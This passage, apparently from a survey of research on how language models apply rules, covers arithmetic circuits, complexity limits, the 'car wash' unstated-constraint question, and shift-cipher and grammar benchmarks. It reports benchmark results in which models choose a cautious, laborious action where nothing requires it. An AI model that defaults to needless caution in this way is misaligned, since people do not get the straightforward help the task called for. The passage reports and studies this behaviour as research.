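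The first layer's attention attaches each variable's name to its number. The second layer's attention uses the names to fetch the right numbers and passes them to the MLP, which adds them with the same kind of periodic functions as in Nanda and colleagues' network. The MLP receives nearly the same vector whether the sum contains the numbers themselves or variables that stand for them. When Exoo and colleagues ran this adding circuit alone on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, it got all but two right.

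The network learned to add first and to look up variables later. To generalize, it needed about a quarter of all number pairs in its training data, and sums of two variables had to appear at least a fifth as often as sums of plain numbers. The detailed analysis covers a single training run, though the attention patterns were the same in other runs.

### A missing line in the rule

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a task in which interpolating between similar examples gives the wrong answer. The task addresses a possible objection that the networks described above only interpolate, since sines and cosines are smooth functions.

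The task uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells with values 0 or 1 that all update together by a fixed rule. In the main test, a cell's next value is the XOR of its current value and its two neighbours' values, so it is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. The rule can be written as a table of eight lines, one for each pattern of three bits. Gray hid one line by excluding every cell with that pattern from the training loss.

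Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which gives 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one bit (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. The three that differ in two bits give 1, and 000 gives 0. If a method lets the known patterns vote, with weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ for one, two and three differing bits, the balance in favour of the right answer is

−3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃,

which is never above zero. Gray proves similar results for several standard statistical methods, including Gaussian processes and random forests.

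The network could still work out the missing line from its effects on later steps, because it predicted four time steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value in a hidden cell causes errors in the predictions for nearby cells one step later, and many of those cells do count towards the loss. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps contain enough information to determine the hidden values, but one step does not.

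After 50 epochs, only 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing line, meaning they predicted at least 70% of the hidden cells correctly. Gray then trained for 220 epochs on the six patterns on which every run had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded, some with perfect accuracy. All 13 failures were on two of the six patterns. In two networks with perfect accuracy, the first layer gathered information about the neighbours and the second computed the XOR.

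Success depended heavily on the training method. Gray compared methods on a more complicated rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden. Accuracy on the hidden cells was 96.7% when the network passed its probabilities on to the next step, 65.5% when it first rounded them to 0 or 1, and 63.1% when it predicted only one step. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 62.5%. All ten runs of the best method still succeeded with 14 patterns hidden, but none did with 16 hidden.

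Gray added a second test with ordinary next-token training, because language models don't learn by passing probabilities from one time step to the next. It used seven operations on the binary digits of numbers from 0 to 63: XOR, OR, AND, NOR, NAND, and shifts by one place to the left or right. The network received five numbers. The first four showed the effect of two unnamed operations in sequence, and the network had to identify both and apply them again with the fifth number in place of the third. Given 22, 12, 9, 27 and 5, for example, it should find XOR followed by OR, since 22 XOR 12 is 26 and 26 OR 9 is 27. No other pair fits. It should then write 22 XOR 12 = 26 and 26 OR 5 = 31.

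Gray trained the network on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations and repeated the experiment with each pair held out in turn. Accuracy on the held-out pair averaged 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%, while the best interpolation method averaged 4.3%. When the network learned to name the operations without writing any intermediate calculation, accuracy fell from 73% to 29% for XOR followed by OR, and from 28% to 6% for a right shift followed by XOR.

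These experiments refute the claim that transformers can only interpolate. They don't show that a network can find a rule without evidence, since the visible data determined the missing line. The second test is also a weak case of learning an exact rule, because the network got only 88% to 94% right even on pairs from its training. Gray also ran a program that built a table for each operation from the same training data and then tried every pair. It scored above 99% on the seven held-out pairs with reported results.

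### What one pass can compute

Some rules are probably impossible to compute in a single forward pass, however good the training. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that theorists compare transformers with circuits of logic gates, in which a fixed number of layers corresponds to a fixed depth. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers in a single forward pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates plus majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

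Such circuits can count and add long numbers. Most theorists believe these circuits can't evaluate every nested logical formula, or follow five objects through an arbitrarily long series of rearrangements. These tasks belong to NC¹, a class in which the circuit's depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, so the limits on transformers depend on the assumption that they do.

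Many procedures that look sequential can be carried out by a shallow network. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied finite automata, which read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. Processing 100 symbols one at a time takes 100 steps. But a network can work out the combined effect of symbols 1 and 2, of symbols 3 and 4, and so on, at the same time, then keep combining the results in pairs. Eight symbols take three rounds, and 100 take seven. Liu and colleagues proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut of this kind, and that many have one whose depth doesn't grow with the input's length. Parity, for example, is the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Attention can count the 1s, and an MLP can look up whether the count is odd.

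Transformers learned accurate shortcuts in practice. Liu and colleagues trained them on 19 automata with strings of 100 symbols, and the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on each. In the parity training strings, each symbol was a 1 half the time, so nearly every full string contained between 35 and 65 of them. Accuracy fell when the proportion of 1s changed, and the networks also failed on longer strings. Counting the 1s and then looking up the answer is an exact method, but these networks had apparently learned the lookup only for counts that were common in training. When Liu and colleagues instead trained a transformer to write out the state after each symbol, with its attention weighted towards recent tokens, it kept perfect accuracy on both tests.

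### What written steps add

Written steps get around the depth limit because each token goes back into the network as input. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this an increase in "effective depth". If a five-layer network writes 200 tokens, information can pass through up to 1,000 layers in sequence.

Feng and colleagues proved that, if the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can directly output the value of arithmetic expressions of every length, even when the arithmetic is modulo a prime. However, a five-layer transformer of constant width can write out the solution line by line. The researchers also trained networks on arithmetic and three other tasks. Networks trained to answer directly were mostly less than 60% accurate, while those trained on worked solutions could write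 full solutions, including for problems longer than those in training.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved a more general result about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The transformer in the proof writes one token per step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. To choose the next step, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head. It adds up the earlier moves to find the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote.

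The power of this method depends on the number of tokens the transformer may write for an input of length n:

| Tokens before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Includes every finite automaton |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Checking a proposed solution to a constraint problem is in P, but finding one may not be, so writing a polynomial number of tokens doesn't guarantee that a model will find a solution. A polynomial number of tokens can also be far too many to write in practice.

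The construction relies on idealizations such as attention spread evenly over the best-matching positions and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a newer proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

### What training finds

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them from examples, and it often fails. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives parity as an example. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak hand-built a transformer that solves parity exactly, but standard training did not find a solution.

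*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) checked seven theories of what transformers can do against training results. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. On parity, the networks failed to fit even their training data, which suggests that the problem was in training rather than in what the network can represent. Liu and colleagues' networks did learn parity, probably because the training data gave the correct state after every symbol.

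In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), two-layer transformers learned one of two methods for sorting lists, depending on the random seed and the length of the training lists. Only one of the methods worked on lists longer than those in training.

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which step-by-step procedures a transformer can learn from short traces and then carry out in longer ones. Under an idealized model of training, with a fixed vocabulary, they could guarantee this only for problems in TC⁰, the class that already limits transformers that write no trace. One obstacle is finding the latest entry for a tape cell among many similar entries, which gets harder as the trace grows. They address this by giving each cell its own label and recording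 only changes of value, so the network can work out the current value by counting changes. Formats like this helped small transformers solve longer problems and improved the answers of open language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can learn length-generalizing transformers in every case, and that even for one restricted class, a learner may need training strings of exponential length. These are worst-case results, and particular tasks can be much easier.

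Training on text also differs from the conditions under which the small networks learned their rules. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained only on about 3,800 questions, each repeated thousands of times, under strong weight decay. In a language model's training text, sums are scattered among everything else, and a rough method that gets most of them right probably lowers the loss almost as much as an exact one. Altabaa and colleagues also found that pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch, so results for one kind may not hold for the other. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that rules and cruder heuristics can coexist in a model, so even a language model that contains a rule may answer a given question with a heuristic.

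## The car wash question and unstated constraints

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk.

The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. The prompt doesn't state this decisive condition, so the model has to supply it from general knowledge, whereas an addition problem contains everything the model needs. This difficulty is related to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969 and which includes working out which of the many unstated facts about a situation matter.

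### How models answered

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich had each model choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven models chose "drive" on a single run. When Wunderlich repeated the question ten times, only five chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose it seven times, and 33 models, including GPT-5.2, never did.

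Some right answers came with bad reasons. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose "walk".

Models from the summer of 2026 do better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 all chose "drive" in *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, a poll by Opper, the company that ran the 53-model test. But each model answered only once, and a single answer can be misleading. The slightly older GPT-5.5 chose "walk" in Opper's *I want to wash my car* and "drive" in another Opper poll.

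The question may also have been in the newer models' training data. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, says the question no longer works as a test because models have learned it from the web. Claude Fable 5's answer called it "a classic trick question". Researchers need questions that haven't gone viral to test whether models handle unstated conditions in general.

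### How much the distance counts

The study by Li and colleagues exists in two versions, and the second corrects parts of the first. The March 2026 version began with six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models didn't write an answer. The researchers fixed the start of the final line and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A score of +2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive". Average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, and every model gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in all six phrasings of the question.

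Li and colleagues then replaced either the distance phrase or the goal phrase and measured how far the score moved. Changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal. However, the two changes were not equal in size, since the distance changed from 100 metres to 100 kilometres and the goal changed from washing the car to buying a coffee. In the revised version, which adds a seventh model, two milder kinds of replacement give ratios from 0.5 to 37. The researchers now treat the ratio only as a rough ranking.

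A more informative experiment varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. In every model, the curves of preference against distance had similar shapes for the two trips, with correlations of at least 0.80. The preference for walking to the coffee shop should fade as the distance grows, but a model that took account of the need to bring the car would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance.

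The March version described the models' use of distance as approximately independent of the goal, which is too strong. The car wash curve was lower in every model, so the goal made driving more likely. Qwen3-4B switched to driving at 1 kilometre for the car wash and at 10 kilometres for coffee. The goal only added to the effect of distance, when it should have determined the answer by itself.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six phrasings, but it apparently reached that answer by the same kind of addition. The goal lowered its score by 2.5 on average, against 10.1 for Qwen3-4B. It got the question right because its preference for walking short distances was so weak. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, its score was +0.9, while Qwen3-4B's was +26.7. But in Wunderlich's test, with slightly different wording and a written reason, the same model chose "drive" in only one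 of ten runs.

### The cautious answer

Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 prompts, to test whether the pattern extends beyond car washes. Most prompts combine a tempting cue, such as nearness, speed or a low price, with an unstated requirement. One example is whether it is quicker to carry a 500-pound gun safe upstairs alone or to hire movers. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and a prompt counted as correct only if all ten answers were right. This standard is strict, since a model with a 95% chance of being right each time would pass only about 60% of prompts.

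In the March version, no model exceeded 75%. A small hint, such as emphasis on the words "my car", raised accuracy by 15 points on average, which suggested that the models had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it without a hint. But 12 of the 14 models did worse when the researchers removed the constraint, for instance by replacing the safe with a desk lamp. Llama 4 Scout fell from 67% to 28%. A model that recommends movers because of the safe's weight should also get the lamp question right. The drop suggests that many of the right answers came from a general preference for the more laborious option, which Li and colleagues call conservative bias.

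The revised version reinterprets much of this. The 75% ceiling came from a mixture of prompts with the constraint, prompts without it and controls, so it didn't measure how often models overcame the cue. On the basic prompts with a constraint, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 84.5% by the same strict standard. The March version also found no steady effect of the cue's strength, but in the revised version, average accuracy on single answers across 19 matched scenarios was 70% with a strong cue, 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one.

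The evidence for conservative bias also needed fixing. The prompts with and without the constraint differed in length by ten words on average, and often in many other ways. The language model's grades for the answers differed from human grades most often on prompts without the constraint. Some of the apparent bias could have come from the rewording or the grading.

Li and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, with 100 matched pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ in one fact and by at most two words in length. Human raters had to agree on the better action for each prompt, and changing the fact had to reverse which action was better. Models choose between two given actions, so a simple program can score the answers. Ten models answered each prompt seven times in July 2026. The table gives results for five of them. The last column counts the pairs in which the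 model's most frequent choice was right for both prompts.

| Model | Right with the constraint | Right without it | Pairs right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 81.6% | 81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of prompts with a constraint, but in 19 pairs it also chose the cautious action when nothing required it. Llama 4 Scout gave the same answer to both prompts in 58 pairs, choosing the cautious action in 39 and the tempting one in 19.

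The paired results are still far better than zero, which is what a program that always chose the cautious action would score. The stronger models changed their answers with the condition in most pairs. When the constraint was present, the remaining errors were concentrated in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 got 47% of these cases right and 100% of every other kind, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right.

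### Prompts that seem to help

Several studies reported that better prompts fix the problem. Jo raised one model's accuracy on the car wash question from 30% to 85% by giving the prompt more structure. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a structured prompt called STAR got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose driving in all 100 runs. The same instructions scored 0% and 30% inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products. The follow-up tested only the original question, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would also have scored 100%.

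Li and colleagues' own remedy had this problem. In the March version, they told models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose by 9 points and GPT-5.4's by 6, apparently because the list brought the hidden condition into the text. The revised version uses the strict standard and separates prompts with a constraint from those without one. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 67% to 57% on the first kind and rose from 28% to 58% on the second, so the instruction had mainly made the model less cautious. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds, but this comparison used the loosely matched prompts.

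On CORE-100, the researchers measured whether a prompt made models more selective. They took the increase in cautious choices where the constraint applied and subtracted the increase where it didn't. They tested four models with three instructions: think step by step, list the preconditions, and break the goal into steps or resources. Of the 12 combinations, only DeepSeek R1 with the instruction to break down the goal showed a gain (about 4 points) that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

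The results of a fourth instruction show how misleading a one-sided test can be. It told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the prompt was unavailable, and to check whether their answer would still work. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious action 31 points more often when it was unnecessary, but no more often when it was required.

These results don't show that written reasoning is useless for such questions. The researchers tried only one wording of each instruction and didn't vary how long the models reasoned. DeepSeek R1 writes a long trace by default, so telling it to think step by step may change little. Claude Opus 4.6 had no errors left to correct on the prompts with a constraint.

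### Noticing a problem and going ahead

A model can also mention the missing condition and then ignore it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the automatic wash. When *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* placed STAR inside the better of the two longer prompts, 7 of 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash and 6 recommended driving, but only 2 did both.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap with 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests include numbers that invite a calculation. A response passes if it identifies the impossibility and refuses to plan around it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the requests, and eight models passed fewer than 30%.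 The average pass rate fell as the requests contained more numbers. These results are weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers selected and rewrote requests to make a strong model fail.

GLM-5.1 passed 27% of the requests. In another 44%, it recognized the problem and carried out the task anyway. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86% of the time after recognizing a trap, but they leave out the responses in which it recognized the trap and refused. Including those responses lowers the figure to about 56% for GLM-5.1, and from 53% to about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

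The researchers took cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked them about the relevant fact on its own. More than 90% of the new answers were right, so the models rarely lacked the knowledge. Instructing models to check first whether the task was feasible raised the pass rate substantially. But every request in the benchmark contained a trap, so the results cannot show whether the instruction also made models refuse feasible tasks.

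### Whether the question is fair

Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, says the failing models are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results partly support this. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 chose "drive" eight times out of ten, while the non-reasoning version never did. But Kimi K2 Thinking chose it only twice, and Sonar Reasoning Pro never did.

People miss the condition too. When Wunderlich had the data company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, 71.5% chose "drive", about the same rate as GPT-5. Respondents chose between two buttons and didn't have to give a reason, so some wrong answers may have been careless clicks. The trained raters of CORE-100 chose the cautious action in 97% of ratings with the constraint and 10% without it. These figures make people look more accurate than they are, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios.

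The question's wording is also open to objection. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive usually implies that both would work, so a cooperative listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5's advice to "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash" fits that reading. Most wrong answers don't, because they cite fuel, time and the environment without mentioning where the car is, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The objection applies less to CORE-100, which excludes scenarios with a debatable answer, though raters gave its prompts only about 3.7 out of 5 for naturalness.

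A model that recommends walking in the car wash question has missed an unstated premise, which is also different from breaking a stated rule. CORE-100 included versions of each scenario that stated the premise. Stating it raised accuracy by 16 points in Llama 4 Scout and 11 in GPT-OSS-120B, while adding a different clause of similar length and grammar had almost no effect. With the premise stated, all ten models chose the right action at least 95% of the time.

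## Applying a stated rule: shift ciphers and grammars

Stating the missing premise removed nearly all the errors in the car wash scenarios, but each question then took only one short step to answer. Decoding shift ciphers and checking strings against a grammar require a model to apply a complete, stated rule many times. Researchers have used both tasks to test how much a model's use of a rule depends on what was common in its training text, and how reliably it applies the rule as the task gets larger.

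### One rule with 25 versions

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one k places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. To decode a message, the reader moves each letter back k places. With k = 3, F goes back to C, D to A and W to T, so FDW means CAT. The cipher with shift k is usually called rot-k, short for "rotate". The same procedure decodes all 25 versions, whatever the message.

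Some shift ciphers appear in writing much more often than others. Internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used rot-3, and explanations of ciphers often start with rot-1. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (*Embers of Autoregression*, 2023) found that these were the three most frequent shifts in a large collection of web text. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 100 ordinary sentences encoded with each of the 25 shifts. The prompt named the shift and included an example, but didn't ask for intermediate steps.

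GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and about half in rot-13. It got less than 3% right with every other shift, including 2% with rot-2, although a person who can shift letters by one and by three can also shift them by two. GPT-3.5 scored 21% on rot-13 and zero on the rest. Both models could spell almost any single-token word, so trouble with spelling doesn't explain these results.

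Accuracy also depended on how probable the message was. With rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but 13% of improbable ones, which the researchers made by inserting unlikely words and shuffling the order. In another test, they changed one word of an ordinary sentence so that the right answer was grammatical but odd. Both models wrote the ordinary sentence more often than the right one. When the message was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 replaced "owl" with "own". On rarer shifts, its answers were sometimes unrelated to the message. For example, it decoded a rot-10 sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

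McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern outside ciphers. GPT-4 calculated (9/5)x + 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, correctly 33% of the time, but never calculated (7/5)x + 31 correctly. It sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned far less often on web pages. With numbers, it scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which are mentioned about equally often, so the difficulty with words didn't come from reversing the order.

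Frequency doesn't fully explain GPT-4's performance, since it did better on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-13, by far the most common shift in the web text. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents than the web text.

### Why the likely sentence wins

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the message with Bayes' rule. For a given coded text, the probability of an output is proportional to

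P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the coded text fits a candidate answer, and the second measures how common that answer is in general. In a cipher, only one answer fits, so the first factor should be zero for every other answer and the second should make no difference. But a trained network rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero.

Suppose a model estimates the fit as 0.9 for "owl" and 0.1 for "own", and "own" is 1,000 times as common at the end of such a sentence. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.9 for "owl" and 100 for "own", so the model favors "own". If the model had learned the cipher better and the fits were 0.9999 and 0.0001, it would favor "owl" by about ten to one. A model that knows the rule less well therefore depends more on what people usually write. This is consistent with the quotations, which appeared on shifts that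 GPT-4 had hardly learned.

Training data can thus make an answer more likely in two ways. A model learns a particular version of a cipher's rule from frequent examples of it, and frequent phrases become likely outputs whatever the input. McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare cases are harder for language models, not that they are impossible, and they expected better prompts to raise the scores.

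### Decoding letter by letter

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested one such prompt, which included a worked example that decoded one letter per line. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B had to decode seven-letter strings in all 25 shift ciphers. The researchers sorted the strings into five groups by probability, from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

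GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it answered without written steps, and averaged 32% when it used them. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used sequences of numbers instead of letters, so it could do the calculation a cipher requires. If the written steps had made it apply that calculation exactly, it should have been nearly perfect on letters too.

The researchers identified three influences on accuracy, which were similar in all three models:

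- Noise. A model can decode a letter by moving back k places or forward 26 − k, so the shorter way takes the smaller of the two numbers. If each one-place move went wrong 1% of the time, a seven-letter word would come out right 81% of the time with rot-3, 43% with rot-12 and 93% with rot-25. GPT-4's accuracy followed this kind of curve, falling up to a shift of 12 and recovering at the highest shifts.
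- Memorization. Rot-13 needs the most moves of all, so noise alone would make it the hardest. Accuracy peaked there instead.
- Probability. In rot-13, GPT-4 got 70% of the most probable words right and 26% of the least probable strings.

In a statistical model that included all three factors, each had a clear effect on GPT-4's answers. The noise is the best evidence that GPT-4 was using the rule, because its accuracy would have no reason to depend on the number of moves if it had only memorized some ciphers. Its mistakes are further evidence. With shifts from 20 to 23, GPT-4 often carried out part of the procedure, moving a letter the right number of places but in the wrong direction. In rot-20, for example, W stands for C, six places forward, and this mistake gives Q, six places back.

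GPT-4's accuracy also depended on writing out the decoded letters. When the researchers had it write an asterisk in place of each letter, accuracy fell back to about the level without steps, much as it did when Wei and colleagues tried rows of dots. Mistakes in the worked example made little difference, apparently because the example showed the format and the model already knew the alphabet from its training.

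### When the answer departs from the steps

After decoding the letters, GPT-4 only had to join them, but it often wrote something else. If the steps gave S, T, A and Z, it might answer STAY. Prabhakar and colleagues compared the decoded letters with the final answer in four sets of 100 examples.

| Words and cipher | Both right | Only letters right | Only answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
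| Probable, rot-4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Probable, rot-13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Improbable, rot-4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Improbable, rot-13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

When the right answer was a probable word, most of the correct final answers followed letter-by-letter decoding that contained errors (34 of 53 in rot-4 and 55 of 70 in rot-13). The same pull towards familiar words caused errors when the right answer was nonsense. In rot-4, GPT-4 decoded every letter of 21 improbable strings correctly but then gave the wrong final answer for 14 of them.

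Such repairs were more common in rot-13 than in rot-4 for both kinds of word. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that in rot-13 GPT-4 could also get the answer directly from the coded word, because it had seen so much rot-13 in training. The size of these effects is uncertain. The paper also reports that final answers were generally less accurate than the written letters, but in these four sets this held only for improbable strings in rot-4.

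Training can determine how much an answer depends on the steps before it. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained versions of a small Qwen model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version learned to write the new equation after every operation. After "subtract 10 from both sides", it wrote −4(2x + 13) = −132, so the next step depended only on the last line. Another version learned to write only the operations and had to keep track of the equation internally.

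Versions that wrote the equation more often were more accurate, and when their answers were correct, their steps were more often correct too. The version that never wrote the equation did no better than a model trained to answer without any steps.

Nadgir and colleagues then replaced some operations in the traces with random ones. A correct solver can undo a random operation and still reach the answer. When they replaced operations 30% of the time, the version that wrote every equation solved 190 problems, and the version that wrote none solved 428. The first version often made a mistake in the new equation and carried it into the later steps. The second was less affected, probably because its answers had depended little on the steps. GPT-4's ability to recover from wrong letters in rot-13 may have a similar explanation.

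Nadgir and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning and pattern recognition are two ends of a spectrum, and that a model's position on it depends on how much earlier text the model needs to predict its next token. Larger models often need only a little. Two Qwen3 models kept at least 90% of their accuracy on GSM8K when they could see only the question and a window of recent text less than a tenth as long as the average reasoning trace.

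### Reasoning models on the same ciphers

OpenAI's first reasoning model scored higher on the ciphers than earlier models, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the sentence was. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the September 2024 version of o1-preview and found that its accuracy was 92% on the most probable sentences and 47% on the least probable. The model decoded rot-12 about as well as rot-13 when the sentence was probable, but did worse on rot-12 when the sentence was less probable. Similarly, it sorted lists equally well in alphabetical and reverse order, but did worse in reverse order when every word began with "i".

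OpenAI hid o1's traces but reported their length, which showed differences between tasks that accuracy did not. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens when working with second letters. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a bias towards probable text may affect the model while it writes its trace, or when it chooses among several possible answers.

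Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, repeated the seven-letter-word test with newer models, using 25 words for each of the 25 shifts. With a plain instruction to work step by step, Llama 3.1 405B got 44% right, GPT-4o 80%, and the reasoning model o3-mini between 94% and 98%, depending on its reasoning-effort setting. At its best, o3-mini made ten errors in 625 words, so rare shifts can't have been much harder for it overall.

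Prompts still made a large difference. Chen and colleagues had models study three sample questions and write their own instructions for the task, which raised Llama 3.1 405B's score to 61%. The largest models gained most on uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. A different prompt cut o3-mini's score from 98% to 25%, mainly because it gave answers in the wrong format. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a model failed to decode the text.

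Chen and colleagues used only the most probable of the five groups of words, so the answers looked like ordinary text. On these, o3-mini, a model from early 2025, applied the rule almost without error at every shift. The results do not show whether it would also decode improbable strings such as "xcbrouw".

### Checking a string against a grammar

A cipher needs no search, because each letter has one correct replacement. In grammar recognition, the rules are also complete, but the model has to work out which ones to use. The grammars in this case are context-free, which means that each rule replaces a single symbol, whatever stands next to it. Here is a grammar with five rules:

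- S → A B
- A → C A
- A → x
- B → y
- C → z

A derivation starts with S and replaces symbols until only lowercase letters remain. The grammar generates the string "z z x y", because S becomes A B, B becomes y, and A becomes C A, then C C A, and finally z z x. It doesn't generate "z x z y". B can produce only the final y, so A would have to produce "z x z". A can produce a string that starts with z only by using A → C A, which leaves "x z" for the second A. That A can produce only a single x or a string that starts with z, so no derivation exists.

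As in the map-colouring problem, one example proves a "yes", while proving a "no" requires ruling out every possibility. Unlike map colouring, this problem has a fast general method. A program works out which symbols can produce each piece of the string, starting with the shortest pieces and combining them. Its running time is proportional to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length takes about eight times the work. A string of 50 symbols offers 20,825 ways to choose a piece and cut it in two. With 500 rules to try at each cut, this makes about 10 million checks, which a computer can do quickly but are far too many for a model to write out.

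### From derivations to guesses

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 200 randomly generated grammars of this kind and strings of 1 to 50 symbols. Each grammar had up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two, such as S → A B, and up to 500 that produce a final symbol, such as B → y. Given the whole grammar and one string, a model had to say whether the grammar generates that string. Because the grammars were new, the models couldn't have memorized the answers.

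The researchers tested eight models in the spring of 2025. They calculated accuracy by averaging the share of correct answers on strings that the grammar generates and the share on strings that it doesn't, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 48.7% |
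| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 47.9% |

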